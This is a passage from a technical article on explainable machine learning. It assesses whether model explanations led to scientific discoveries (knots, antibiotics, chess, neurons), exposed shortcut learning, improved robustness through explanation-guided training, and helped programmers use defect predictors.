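The new term, the injectivity radius, measures roughly how tight the space around the knot is at its tightest point. It is rarely very small, which is probably why ordinary samples hadn't exposed the error. Davies and colleagues warn that what people learn from a model holds only for the kinds of cases it was trained on. In this case, the sample was misleading even though it contained millions of knots.

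Davis (2021) argued in *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* that the network did little beyond establishing that three measurements largely predict the signature, and that people and conventional software did the rest. Davis thought ordinary statistics would probably have been enough, given the few inputs, the simple relationship and the large amount of data. That seems right, and it is a good reason not to credit deep learning with the theorem. But someone using a simpler model would still have had to ask which inputs mattered, so the case supports the idea that explaining a fitted model can lead to knowledge.

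### A class of antibiotics

Wong and colleagues used the same approach to look for drugs against resistant bacteria. They tested 39,312 compounds in the laboratory for activity against *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of serious infections, and for harm to human cells. They used the results to train graph neural networks, which represent a molecule as atoms and the bonds between them. According to *‘Explainable’ AI identifies a new class of antibiotics* (2023), a summary in *Nature*, the search covered more than 12 million compounds.

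To find which part of a molecule accounts for its high score, the team used Monte Carlo tree search, which trims the molecule from the outside in many different ways to find a small piece that the model still scores as active. This resembles the deletion test that keeps only the top-ranked features. If several promising molecules share such a piece, the team hypothesizes that compounds built around it kill bacteria.

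Laboratory experiments could test that hypothesis without relying on the model. Wong and colleagues tested 283 compounds and found that the active ones were disproportionately common in the classes identified from the explanations. One class worked against methicillin-resistant *S. aureus* (MRSA) and enterococci that resist the antibiotic vancomycin, and it reduced MRSA infections in mice.

*Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance*, a later review, calls this a significant advance over black-box methods. It is an advance for learning chemistry, because chemists can use a shared piece to decide which other molecules to make and test, which they can't do with only a list of high-scoring molecules. The advantage for finding drugs is less clear. The review's example of a black-box discovery is halicin, an antibiotic that an earlier network identified without an explanation, although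 it hardly resembled known antibiotics.

The explanation also did not show how the compounds work. A piece of a molecule that is associated with antibacterial activity could interfere with the cell's membrane, its proteins or something else, and the model had no data to distinguish these possibilities. Finding the mechanism took further experiments.

### Chess concepts for grandmasters

The knot and antibiotic studies both produced results people could write down. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to pass on AlphaZero's knowledge that nobody had put into words. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, became stronger than any human at chess by playing against itself, without studying human games.

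AlphaZero's network represents a chess position as a long list of numbers. The team treated a concept as a direction in the space of these lists, so that positions with more of the concept lie further along it. They searched for such directions mathematically and kept only concepts that were teachable, meaning that another AI system could learn them from examples, and that contained information absent from human games. For each of these concepts, the team turned positions that illustrated it well into puzzles, with AlphaZero's move as the answer.

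Four grandmasters took part, all current or former world champions. They solved some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, gives their scores:

| Player | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

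All four players improved, but the numbers are small. The percentages are consistent with 12 puzzles per phase for players 1 to 3 and 16 for player 4, which would mean gains of five, three, two and one puzzles. If each player had been equally likely to do better or worse the second time, there would be about a 1 in 16 chance that all four improved.

The study also had no comparison group. The grandmasters might have improved as much if they had spent the same time on ordinary puzzles, or on AlphaZero's games in general, where they could have got used to the program's style. Schut and colleagues call the human study preliminary and its result a proof of concept.

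Another limitation is that the puzzles and their answers both came from AlphaZero. The study tested whether people could learn to choose AlphaZero's moves, and relied on AlphaZero's strength as evidence that those moves were good. This is reasonable in chess, where programs play far better than people and anyone can check a move by playing on. It would be riskier in medicine, as the pneumonia case shows.

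### Describing neurons in words

Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, automated most of this process and applied it to the visual system of macaque monkeys. They studied 438 neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and 205 in V4, a later area for which no general mathematical description exists. They began with "digital twins", networks trained on recordings from monkeys looking at photographs. A twin predicts how strongly each neuron would respond to any image.

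For each neuron, the team ran 1.2 million photographs through the twin and selected the 15 with the highest predicted response and the 15 with the lowest. A language model captioned these in detail and condensed the captions into a short description of what excited or suppressed the neuron. In V4 this was typically a combination of shape, colour and texture. An image generator then drew new pictures from the descriptions, and the twin predicted the neuron's response to them.

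For 96.1% of V4 neurons, the pictures intended to excite the neuron produced a predicted response above the 95th percentile of responses to natural images. Randomly chosen photographs did this for about 10% of neurons. Pictures intended to suppress the neuron produced a predicted response below the 5th percentile for 97.6% of V4 neurons but only 56% of V1 neurons, perhaps because very simple visual features are hard to describe in words.

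This case has the most impressive numbers of the four. They are strong evidence that the descriptions fit the twins, but weaker evidence that they fit the monkeys' neurons. The study used the twin both to select the photographs behind each description and to test the pictures generated from it. If the twin models a neuron incorrectly, the description may fit the twin but not the neuron. The twins were trained on real recordings, so they probably model many neurons correctly, but the study doesn't show which ones. The remaining experiment is to show the generated pictures to monkeys and record the same neurons.

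### Recovering a law or checking a model

Physicists use models both to look for new laws and to speed up calculations whose physics they already know. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, June 2026) reviews how the field uses these two terms. In the paper, interpretability concerns a model's structure, and explainability concerns its scientific content, meaning how far people can connect that structure to what they know about the subject. If a physicist can see which patterns a network detects in images of galaxies but cannot relate them to anything physical, the network is interpretable but not explainable by these definitions.

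They also separate explaining a model to validate it from explaining it to discover something. In validation, physicists already know roughly what the answer should depend on. They might rank the inputs by Shapley values, or test the model in extreme conditions where theory gives a clear answer. They trust the model more if the results match what they expect, but a match doesn't teach them any new physics. In discovery, the interesting results are those that differ from what physicists expected.

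Their example uses symbolic regression, a method that searches for a short formula to fit the data. Suppose Isaac Newton had applied it to measurements of gravity and obtained

*V*(*r*) = −*GMm*/*r* + *α*/*r*³.

*V* is the potential energy of two masses *M* and *m* at distance *r*, and *G* is the gravitational constant. The term with *G* is Newton's law, while the term with *α* is unexpected. Newton could have blamed the method for allowing needlessly complicated formulas, trusted the model less, or concluded that his theory was incomplete. Physicists today would recognise the extra term, because general relativity adds one of this form to the equation for an orbiting planet. Newton would have had to test it, for instance by checking whether it improved predictions for a planet left out of the data.

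The same surprising result is a warning sign when researchers are validating a model and a possible finding when they are using it to make discoveries. Researchers who haven't decided which they are doing can accept the surprises they like and dismiss the rest as errors. Gambhir and colleagues recommend deciding in advance how to respond to each possible result, to avoid confirmation bias.

### Do explanations only return what experts already believed?

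Sceptics can reply that most explanations of models in science confirm what experts already thought. Experts choose the inputs, so a model can't show that something they left out matters. They are also more likely to publish an explanation that makes sense to them. If a model ranks smoking as the main risk for lung cancer, the ranking is a useful check on the model but adds nothing to what people know about cancer.

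Some of the chess research fits this objection. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and what the network represents. This is remarkable because AlphaZero was not trained on human games, but people who search a network only for human concepts can't discover concepts that are new to humans.

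Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied another chess network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in the network's early layers but only 50–65% in its deeper ones. The deeper layers may contain ideas that people have no names for, or the familiar ideas in a form that is harder to detect. Gambhir and colleagues warn that a search of this kind may fail because of a flaw in the search itself.

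The best counterexample is Davies and colleagues' other result, on a 40-year-old conjecture about symmetric groups, which describe the ways of rearranging a set of objects. The conjecture is that a large, complicated graph determines a certain polynomial. The team trained a network to predict the polynomial from the graph, then used gradients to find the parts of the graph that most affected its predictions. Edges of one type, called extremal reflections, appeared in those parts more often than expected, even though the network's input did not label edges by type.

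This led the mathematicians to a way of splitting the graph in two and to a proof that a formula gives the polynomial for at least one such split. Davis, who was unimpressed by the knot result, accepts that deep learning played a much larger part here and gave the mathematicians information they did not expect.

Researchers could recognise real insight more easily if they wrote down what they expected before they looked at the explanation. The finding should differ from those expectations, and people should be able to state or use it without the model. It should also pass a test that it could have failed, on evidence from outside the model. To show that the explanation was needed, researchers would have to compare it with something simpler, such as a table of correlations or a list of the model's highest-scoring cases. The symmetric-group result comes closest to meeting these conditions.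 The knot theorem is just as secure, but a simpler method might have led to it. The chess concepts were new by design, but nobody has yet stated them in words.

A company that wants to use its risk model to learn what causes outages could run a demanding but practical test. Its engineers would each list the five properties of code they consider most dangerous, then check the model's explanation for a property nobody listed. If they changed that property in a random half of the affected files, and those files then caused fewer outages than the other half, they would have found a cause of outages they hadn't listed.

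## Do explanations make models more robust?

Explanations could make a model more robust in two ways. Developers could read the model's explanations, notice that it relies on a shortcut and fix the model. Or the training algorithm could use human explanations to teach the model to rely on the right evidence. These claims need separate tests, because developers still have to fix any fault that a heat map exposes, and training on human explanations might make a model more robust without improving its heat maps.

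### The cost of a shortcut

Suppose a hospital trains a model to detect a lung disease from X-rays, half of them from patients with the disease. One clinic marks the corner of its images and happens to treat most of the sick patients, so diagnosing from the marker alone would be right 95% of the time in the training data. Diagnosing from the real evidence, a shadow on the lung, would be right 80% of the time. The hospital then uses the model in clinics that add markers at random.

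| The model relies on | Accuracy on the training data | Accuracy in use |
|---|---|---|
| The marker | 95% | 50% |
| The shadow | 80% | 80% |

Training favours relying on the marker, even though the model could use both clues. When the clues disagree in the training data, the marker is right about 83% of the time (assuming their errors are independent), so the most accurate rule is to follow the marker every time. Testing the model on images set aside from training doesn't reveal the problem, because the marker works on those images too. The hospital would see test accuracies of 95% and 80% and wrongly choose the model that relies on the marker.

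For the same reason, a successful repair can look like a failure. Making the model rely on the shadow instead of the marker lowers accuracy by 15 points on images like the old ones but raises it by 30 points in the new clinics. The repair is worth making only if the marker's accuracy in use falls below 80%, and the hospital can't tell from its old images whether it will.

### Shortcuts that explanations have exposed

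Researchers call a model that relies on a shortcut a "Clever Hans", after a horse that seemed to understand human language. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans was responding to subtle facial expressions and could not answer when he couldn't see the questioner's face.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) describe the best-known machine-learning case in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. They compared a neural network with an older kind of image classifier on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. Both recognised horses well. To explain the predictions, the team used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the model and divides it among the pixels.

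The heat map highlighted the horse and its rider for the neural network, but for the older classifier it highlighted the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag naming their source. When the team cut out the tag, the older classifier became much less confident that the image showed a horse, while the neural network was hardly affected. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier's output changed from "car" to "horse".

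Nobody can inspect thousands of heat maps by hand, so the team also wrote a program to group similar ones. For the older classifier's horse predictions, it found four groups: maps that highlighted a horse and rider, hurdles and other surroundings, a tag on an upright photograph, and a tag on a wide one. The program also revealed a shortcut in the neural network that the team had missed when looking through heat maps for all 20 classes. The network accepts only square images, so the software had padded the others at the edges. The padding around aeroplanes was usually plain blue, and the network had learned to use this as a sign of an aeroplane.

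These cases made hunting for shortcuts a popular use of explanations. But they are selected examples, so they don't show how many shortcuts the heat maps missed or how often a highlighted corner meant nothing. The heat maps also only suggested the shortcuts, and it took editing the images to confirm them.

### Looking for a fault nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, measured explanations' misses and false alarms by planting shortcuts in the training data. They trained models to judge bone age from hand X-rays, assess knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. In some training sets, they gave every image of one class a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background.

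To check that a model had learned the shortcut, they added the signal to images that the model had placed in other classes. They counted the model as faulty if more than 85% of these images moved to the marked class. They counted a model as sound if no signal moved more than 10% of the images.

The team then compared attribution maps of tagged images with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. On their similarity scale, identical images score 1 and unrelated ones close to 0. These are the scores for dog breeds:

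| Attribution method | Faulty model, which relies on the tag | Sound model, which ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag almost equally whether or not the model used it, so a developer would have learned very little from seeing a bright tag. The methods did better on hand X-rays, where integrated gradients scored 0.67 for the faulty model and 0.46 for the sound one. Guided backpropagation matched the ideal map best but was also the most prone to false alarms. This fits the earlier finding that it behaves like an edge detector, since a tag has sharp edges whichever model is used. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

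A developer who doesn't suspect the tag may check the model only on images without tags, and then no heat map can highlight one.

The team also tested TCAV, which measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept the user defines. It detected reliance on the tag and the stripes with few false alarms, but only when the user thought to test for them. When the user tested only medical concepts, the faulty and sound models looked alike.

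Finally, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated dog-breed models from 1 (definitely don't deploy) to 5 (definitely deploy). The researchers warned some of them about possible shortcuts. These are the median ratings for the faulty models:

| What people saw | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 3 | 2 |
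| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

The explanations made people slightly more cautious, but a rating of 3 is not a rejection. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the faulty models.

In reply, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to score explanations and argues that some may be able to detect unknown shortcuts. Still, explanations seem much better at confirming a suspected shortcut than at revealing an unsuspected one, and adding the tag to some images confirms a suspicion more directly. To find unsuspected faults, sorting the heat maps of a whole dataset is more promising than looking at a few, because the dataset will include images that contain the shortcut.

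### Putting the explanation into the training

Explanation-guided learning trains a model on human rationales as well as correct answers. A rationale is the part of an input that a person has marked as the right evidence for the answer, such as an outline of the shadow on the lung. In the usual form, the training algorithm minimises

loss = *L*(*f*(*x*), *y*) + λ × *D*(ξ(*f*, *x*, *y*), *E*).

The first term penalises wrong answers. In the second, ξ is an attribution for the model *f* on input *x* with correct answer *y*, *E* is the rationale, and *D* measures how far apart ξ and *E* are. The guidance weight λ sets how much this difference counts.

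An influential early version comes from Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*. People mark the evidence that the model should not use, and the loss is

*L* = −Σₙ Σₖ *yₙₖ* log *ŷₙₖ* + λ₁ Σₙ Σᵢ [ *Aₙᵢ* × ∂(Σₖ log *ŷₙₖ*)/∂*xₙᵢ* ]² + λ₂ Σⱼ *θⱼ*².

- The first term is the ordinary penalty for wrong answers. For each example *n*, *yₙₖ* is 1 for the correct class *k* and 0 for the others, and *ŷₙₖ* is the probability that the model gives to class *k*. The penalty grows as the probability of the correct class falls.
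- The second term is the gradient penalty. *Aₙᵢ* is 1 if a person has marked feature *i* of example *n* as irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. The derivative is the input gradient of the log probabilities, summed over the classes.
- The third term keeps the model's parameters *θⱼ* small, a standard precaution against overfitting.

Ross and colleagues set λ₁ to 1,000 in most of their experiments. At that setting, a gradient of 0.05 at one forbidden pixel adds 1,000 × 0.05² = 2.5 to the loss, about as much as giving the correct class a probability of 8%.

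They chose to shrink the gradients of irrelevant features rather than enlarge those of relevant ones, because nobody knows how large a relevant feature's gradient should be. When the model is confident, even a relevant feature can have a small gradient.

Their main test used images of handwritten digits. They added a grey square to a random corner of each image and made its shade depend on the digit in the training data but not in the test data. An ordinary network scored 99.6% in training and 55% on the test. With the penalty on the squares, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same as for a network trained on digits without squares.

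Only a small share of the training images may need marking. In an artificial task with two equally valid rules, Ross and colleagues could make the network switch rules by marking about 5% of them. If every small batch of training data included some marked images, 50 were enough, or 0.2% of the data.

They also proposed a method for people who don't know which features to mark as forbidden. It trains a model, forbids the features with the largest gradients, trains another model and repeats. A person then chooses among the models, which rely on different evidence. On the digits, the second model avoided the squares, but some later models used them again.

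Choosing λ₁ is harder than usual. Developers normally try several values and keep the one that scores best on held-out data, but if that data contains the shortcut, a model that uses the shortcut will score better, as it would in the hospital's test. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about the same size. They found that being off by a factor of ten made little difference.

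The penalty limits the gradient only at the training examples, so a model can keep the penalty low and still depend on the feature. Suppose a marker pixel is always either black or white. A network could be nearly insensitive to small changes near either value but switch its answer somewhere in between. The gradient and the penalty would then be close to zero on every training image, even though the answer still depended on the marker.

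### Gradient penalties and adversarial examples

Researchers have also applied gradient penalties to every feature at once, which requires no rationale. The purpose is to resist adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered very slightly to fool a model. If an attacker can change each pixel by at most ε, and ε is small, the loss can rise by about

ε × Σᵢ |∂*L*/∂*xᵢ*|.

Attackers often use the same gradients that people look at as explanations, so smaller gradients give an attacker less to exploit. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018) proposes that smoothing these gradients should make a network both easier to interpret and harder to fool.

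The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the model learns from inputs altered to fool it. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) found that gradient penalties worked at least as well, and that combining the two worked better. The penalty slightly more than doubled the training time per batch. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) called the evidence mixed, because penalties had not matched adversarial training that refines each attack over several steps. It introduced a faster version that was competitive with such training, and trained networks on ImageNet, a very large photograph collection, in 33 hours on four consumer graphics cards.

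*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) tested a penalised network on ImageNet against a standard set of attacks that could change each colour value by up to 4 steps out of 255. The network classified 51.58% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 56.12% for the best adversarially trained network. It was slightly more accurate on unaltered images, and training it took 60% as much computation as a common form of adversarial training.

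Gradient penalties therefore make image classifiers harder to fool. But we can't infer much from this about whether rationales help, because these networks were trained without being shown which evidence was right. Gradient penalties also wouldn't solve the hospital's problem. Adding a marker changes some pixels by far more than 4 steps, so a network could resist every tiny change and still diagnose patients from the marker.

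### A controlled test of four training methods

Dembinsky and colleagues checked whether guided training changes what a model relies on or only what its explanations look like. They pasted pictures of clothing onto small photographs and trained networks to name the item. This gave them an exact outline of every item to use as the rationale. Each dataset had 20,000 training images in ten classes and one of three shortcuts:

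- a coloured square in the top left corner, similar to a hospital tag;
- a background that tended to go with the item, such as one kind of scene behind most of the shoes;
- a colour cast over the whole image, similar to the effect of a particular scanner.

The shortcut matched the correct class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. In the main test set, it matched in only 10% of images, the rate expected by chance with ten classes. The researchers trained a ResNet18, a standard convolutional network, from scratch. They also used a vision transformer, a newer design, which had been pretrained on ImageNet.

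They compared four additions to the loss:

| Objective | What it adds to the loss | Uses the model's attributions? |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The error on a copy of the image that shows only the item: CrossEntropy(*f*(*x* with item only), *y*) | No |
| Uncertainty | A penalty for confident answers when the item is hidden: KL(*f*(*x* without item), equal probabilities) | No |
| Invariance | The share of attribution outside the item: Σᵢ ξᵢ(1 − *Eᵢ*) | Yes |
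| Alignment | The mismatch between the attribution map and the outline: 1 − cos(ξ, *E*) | Yes |

CrossEntropy is the ordinary penalty for wrong answers, and KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. *Eᵢ* is 1 for pixels inside the outline and 0 for pixels outside it, and ξᵢ is a pixel's share of the attribution, which is computed from input gradients.

Sufficiency improved accuracy most, by up to 4.8 percentage points on average. Invariance and Alignment produced the plausibility gains of up to 14 points mentioned earlier, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points on average. Uncertainty rarely helped. Combining all four objectives helped with some of the coloured squares but often lost much of the gain from Sufficiency, so the objectives seemed to interfere with one another.

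The gains depended on the shortcut. Guidance did almost nothing on clean images or when the shortcut was weak, as expected when there is little to repair. Sufficiency worked best against the coloured squares and strongly predictive backgrounds, because keeping only the item removes both, but it can't remove a colour cast, which also tints the item. This is a serious limitation for medical images, where differences between scanners can affect every pixel. The transformer showed the same pattern but had less room for improvement.

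To check that the models had changed what they relied on, the team showed them the item alone and the shortcut alone, and calculated

preference = accuracy on the item alone − accuracy on the shortcut alone.

Without guidance, networks trained with coloured squares recognised the square better than the clothing, even when the two had matched only half the time. Sufficiency most reliably shifted this advantage toward the clothing. Uncertainty sometimes made networks worse at recognising the square, but often made them worse at recognising the clothing too.

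More accurate models did not always have more faithful explanations. When the background matched the item 95% of the time, Sufficiency made the ResNet18 more accurate and more reliant on the clothing. But all six attribution methods then scored lower in a deletion test.

With the combined objectives and a square that matched 95% of the time, the ResNet18 became more accurate and relied more on the clothing. Its heat maps became more plausible but did worse in the deletion test. Dembinsky and colleagues think that the training shifted the explanations toward the clothing more than it shifted the model. A developer who judged this repair by the heat maps would overestimate how much it had fixed.

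Sufficiency is a way of editing the training data with help from a person who knows where the evidence is. It doesn't involve calculating an explanation of the model, so the experiment supports collecting rationales much more than it supports making a model's attributions match them.

### Did the test data help to choose the guidance weight?

The paper gives two accounts of how the team chose λ. The main text and figure captions say the researchers picked the value with the highest accuracy on the shifted test set, which they also used to report the gains. An appendix says they tuned λ on separate validation data. If the main text is right, the gains are somewhat too high, because the guided models were selected for their scores on the test set and the unguided model was not.

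The team tried five values, so the effect is probably modest. Suppose guidance did nothing, and the scores for the five values varied by chance with a standard deviation of half a point. The best of the five would still score about 0.6 points above average. That is a large part of a 1.6-point gain but a small part of a 4.8-point gain, so the advantage of Sufficiency would probably hold up in a cleaner test, while the smaller gains from Invariance and Alignment might not.

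To pick λ this way, a developer needs labelled images in which the shortcut no longer works. Many developers don't have such images, and those who do could simply add some of them to the training data.

### Why two other studies disagree

Two studies that used rationales in very different ways disagree most sharply over whether they help. Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, found no benefit on three language datasets. One tested whether a model could tell if one sentence follows from another, and the other two tested whether it could identify the relationship, such as marriage, between two things named in a sentence.

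The explanations were sentences that people had written about training examples. One of them points out that a baby in a story need not be blonde, because not all babies are. For each new case *x*, a search model retrieved explanations *e* of other cases, and a language model called RoBERTa read them together with *x*:

*p*(*y* | *x*) = Σₑ *p*(*e* | *x*) × *p*(*y* | *x*, *e*).

Here *p*(*e* | *x*) is the weight the search model gives to explanation *e*, and *p*(*y* | *x*, *e*) is RoBERTa's probability for answer *y* when given *e*. The system never retrieved a case's own explanation, which could have given away the answer.

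In nine comparisons, with 5,000 to about 549,000 training examples, the explanations changed accuracy by −0.35 to +0.63 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. On one dataset, doubling the ordinary training examples from 5,000 to 10,000 raised accuracy by 1.28 points.

The same method worked very well on an artificial task. The model was given 20 numbers and had to predict whether one particular number appeared more often than another. A code at the start determined which numbers to compare, and the explanations gave the meaning of each code. With 5,000 examples, accuracy was below 65% without explanations and above 98% with them. Accuracy without explanations reached only 87% even with 50,000 examples.

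Hase and Bansal conclude that explanations help only if they supply something the model can't easily infer from the input. The system must also be able to find relevant explanations, learn how to interpret them and apply them to new cases. Both of its parts have to work fairly well before they can be trained together. Hase and Bansal suspect that the real datasets fail at least one of these conditions, but they don't know which.

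They also tested a task with a shortcut. In the training data, a second pair of numbers always gave the same answer as the right pair, but at test time it agreed only by chance. Explanations that named only the right pair didn't help, and accuracy stayed at around 75%. The model had probably learned to answer yes if either pair indicated yes. A person would take such an explanation as an instruction to ignore the other pair, but the model processed it only as extra numbers at the end of the list.

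Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, reported large gains with small sets of images. Their training alternates between two steps:

1. Update the whole network on the correct answers in the usual way.
2. Cut the image down to its rationale, then adjust one extra layer so that the features the network extracts from the full image resemble those from the cut one.

The second step minimises KL(softmax(*f*(*x*′)), softmax(*m*(*f*(*x*)))), where *x*′ is the cut image, *f* is the part of the network that extracts features, *m* is the extra layer, and softmax turns the features into proportions. Only *m* changes in this step. Tao and Shokri attribute earlier failures partly to adding the two goals into a single loss, because the goals can push the same parameters in opposite directions.

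They tested the method on simple drawings of foxes and cats, which differ in the shape of the head, and on photographs of two bird species that differ mainly in the size of the beak. These are average accuracies over 30 training runs:

| Training images | Answers only | With the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues | Two-step training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 drawings | 59.4% | 61.0% | 75.0% |
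| 100 drawings | 62.1% | 60.1% | 79.9% |
| 500 drawings | 75.4% | 78.5% | 87.4% |
| 1,000 drawings | 83.7% | 81.5% | 90.3% |
| 30 birds | 62.7% | 67.3% | 77.7% |
| 60 birds | 68.4% | 74.9% | 86.0% |

Tao and Shokri write that the gradient penalty rarely beats training on answers alone. This is slightly too negative, since the penalty did better in four of the six rows here, though it did worse in all three tests on a further set of drawings. Results varied so much between runs that many of these differences could be due to chance.

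The two-step method also did best when the researchers planted a shortcut. They put a coloured square in each bird photograph, green for one species and red for the other, and tested on photographs without squares. With 60 training images, two-step training reached 87.8%, compared with 69.8% for training on answers only and 73.3% for the gradient penalty.

Tao and Shokri tuned their own method more than the answers-only networks they compared it with. For their method, they tried several learning rates, which control how much each update changes the network, and kept the best combination. They trained the answers-only networks at a single rate, ten times higher than the one they usually chose for the main network in their method. Results on very small datasets can be sensitive to the learning rate, so better tuning may explain some of the gain, though it is unlikely to explain all of it.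 A fair test would tune both methods equally.

The studies differ in almost every respect:

| | Hase and Bansal | Tao and Shokri |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | A language model that had already learned from a large amount of text | A small image network with no previous training |
| Training examples | 5,000 to about 549,000 | 10 to 1,500 |
| Explanation | A sentence about a different example | A region of the same image |
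| Use | Extra input when making a prediction | Extra target during training |

The results probably disagree because the models had different amounts left to learn. Fifty drawings fit many rules, and a network with no previous training is not especially likely to learn the one based on the shape of the head. The rationale rules out most of the alternatives. RoBERTa had already learned a lot about language and was given at least 5,000 examples, so a sentence about blonde babies probably added little. In Tao and Shokri's results, the benefit also shrinks as the data grows, from about 18 points with 100 drawings to 7 with 1,000 and 4 with 1,500. Dembinsky and colleagues had 20,000 images, and guidance helped only where a strong shortcut made the correct answers misleading.

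The form of the explanation probably matters too. RoBERTa had to work out what a sentence about one case implied for another, whereas a network has no explanation to interpret when the training algorithm cuts an image down to the bird's beak, because the rest of the picture is gone. No study has varied these factors one at a time, so it isn't clear how much each contributes.

Rationales are also worth their cost mainly when data is scarce. Tao and Shokri estimate that a label costs 1.2 cents and that marking a region as well adds 3.6 cents. For 100 drawings, both together cost $4.80 and gave 79.9% accuracy, while 500 drawings with labels alone cost $6.00 and gave 75.4%. But 500 with both cost $24.00 and gave 87.4%, while 1,500 with labels alone cost $18.00 and gave 88.1%. Rationales are most valuable when a hospital can't get more images at any price, as with a rare disease.

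## Do explanations make bug predictions useful to programmers?

Most programmers who get a warning from a defect predictor didn't build the model and will never retrain it. They want to find the bug or avoid writing the next one. The best evidence that explanations help them would therefore be bugs found, time saved or bugs prevented.

### What a defect predictor tells a programmer

Prime Video's model scores commits, an approach researchers call just-in-time defect prediction. Other models score whole files before a release. Developers label each file in an earlier release "buggy" if a later bug fix changed it and "clean" if not, then train a model on measurements of the files. The model then estimates the probability that each file in a new release contains a bug.

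*Explainable Software Defect Prediction* (Shin, Aleithan and colleagues, 2021) used a dataset of this kind that covers 32 releases of nine open-source Java projects. Of its 65 measurements for each file, 54 describe properties of the code, such as length and complexity. Another five describe the file's recent history, such as how many changes were made and how many developers made them, and six describe how its developers share ownership. Many of the measurements overlap, so researchers usually keep only 22 to 27.

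None of these measurements shows where the bug is. *Predicting Defective Lines Using a Model-Agnostic Technique* (Wattanakriengkrai, Thongtanunam and colleagues, 2020) found that bug fixes typically changed only 1.2% to 2.5% of the lines in a buggy file. In one project, 46% of the buggy files had only one such line. A programmer who learns that a 1,000-line file has a 70% risk of containing a bug may have to read all of it to find about 12 to 25 faulty lines. If the probability is accurate, three in ten such files contain no bug.

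*Explainable AI for Software Engineering* (Tantithamthavorn, Jiarpakdee and Grundy, 2020) presents three case studies on making bug predictions more useful. One ranks the riskiest lines of code, one gives reasons for a file's score, and one derives rules about what to do and what to avoid. The paper reports measurements only for the line ranking and illustrates the other two with examples.

### Ranking the risky lines

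The line-ranking method, Line-DP, comes from Wattanakriengkrai and colleagues' paper. It has four steps:

1. Count how often each code token, such as a variable name or keyword, appears in each file.
2. Train a model to predict from these counts whether a file is buggy.
3. For each file that the model flags, use LIME to score the tokens, and keep the 20 that raise the predicted risk most.
4. Flag every line that contains at least one of these tokens, and rank the lines by how many they contain.

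The researchers counted a line as defective if a later bug fix changed it. Line-DP flagged 61% of the defective lines, but also 47% of the clean ones. Suppose a 1,000-line file has 20 defective lines. At those rates, Line-DP would flag about 12 of them and about 461 clean lines. A programmer who read only the flagged lines would skip just over half of the file and miss about eight defective lines. About 2.6% of the lines they read would be defective, compared with 2% of the whole file.

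The ranking was more useful than the flags. The top fifth of the ranked lines contained 27% of the defective lines, compared with 17% to 22% for six alternatives, including random guessing and two tools that check code against fixed rules. Programmers following the ranking would typically read 16 clean lines before the first defective one, compared with 10 to 517 for the alternatives. The results were similar when the team trained the model on one release and tested it on the next.

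It isn't clear how much of this gain depends on LIME. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues describe the underlying model as a random forest, but the original paper used logistic regression, which was the best of the five model types tested at identifying buggy files. In a logistic regression, a token's contribution to a file's score is its weight times its count, so no approximation is needed. Wattanakriengkrai and colleagues found that Line-DP caught 22% more defective lines in the top fifth than a version that used the model's own weights. However, that version used the same 20 tokens for every file, while LIME chose 20 for each. A fairer comparison would have used the weights to choose tokens for each file too.

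A token can lead a programmer to the right line without showing what is wrong with it. In one case, "runtime" appeared in 30 of the 33 buggy files in the training data, so Line-DP flagged a line that used "runtime" to print an error message. Developers later fixed that line. In samples of code that developers later fixed, Line-DP was better at finding wrong conditions and arguments than wrong method calls.

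### Reasons and rules for a file

To explain why a model flagged a file, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues apply LIME to a model that uses the ordinary measurements. In their example, a file has a risk of 70%, mainly because it contains many class and method declarations, many developers have edited it, and its main developer owns a small share of it. They suggest that the team reduce the number of declarations and developers and increase the main developer's share.

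A method called LoRMikA turns such reasons into rules with thresholds. For the example file, it recommends:

- fewer than 29 lines of declarations;
- fewer than two developers;
- an ownership share above 0.85;
- fewer than eight blank lines;
- fewer than two output variables.

It also warns against lowering the ratio of comments to code and against adding more minor or junior developers.

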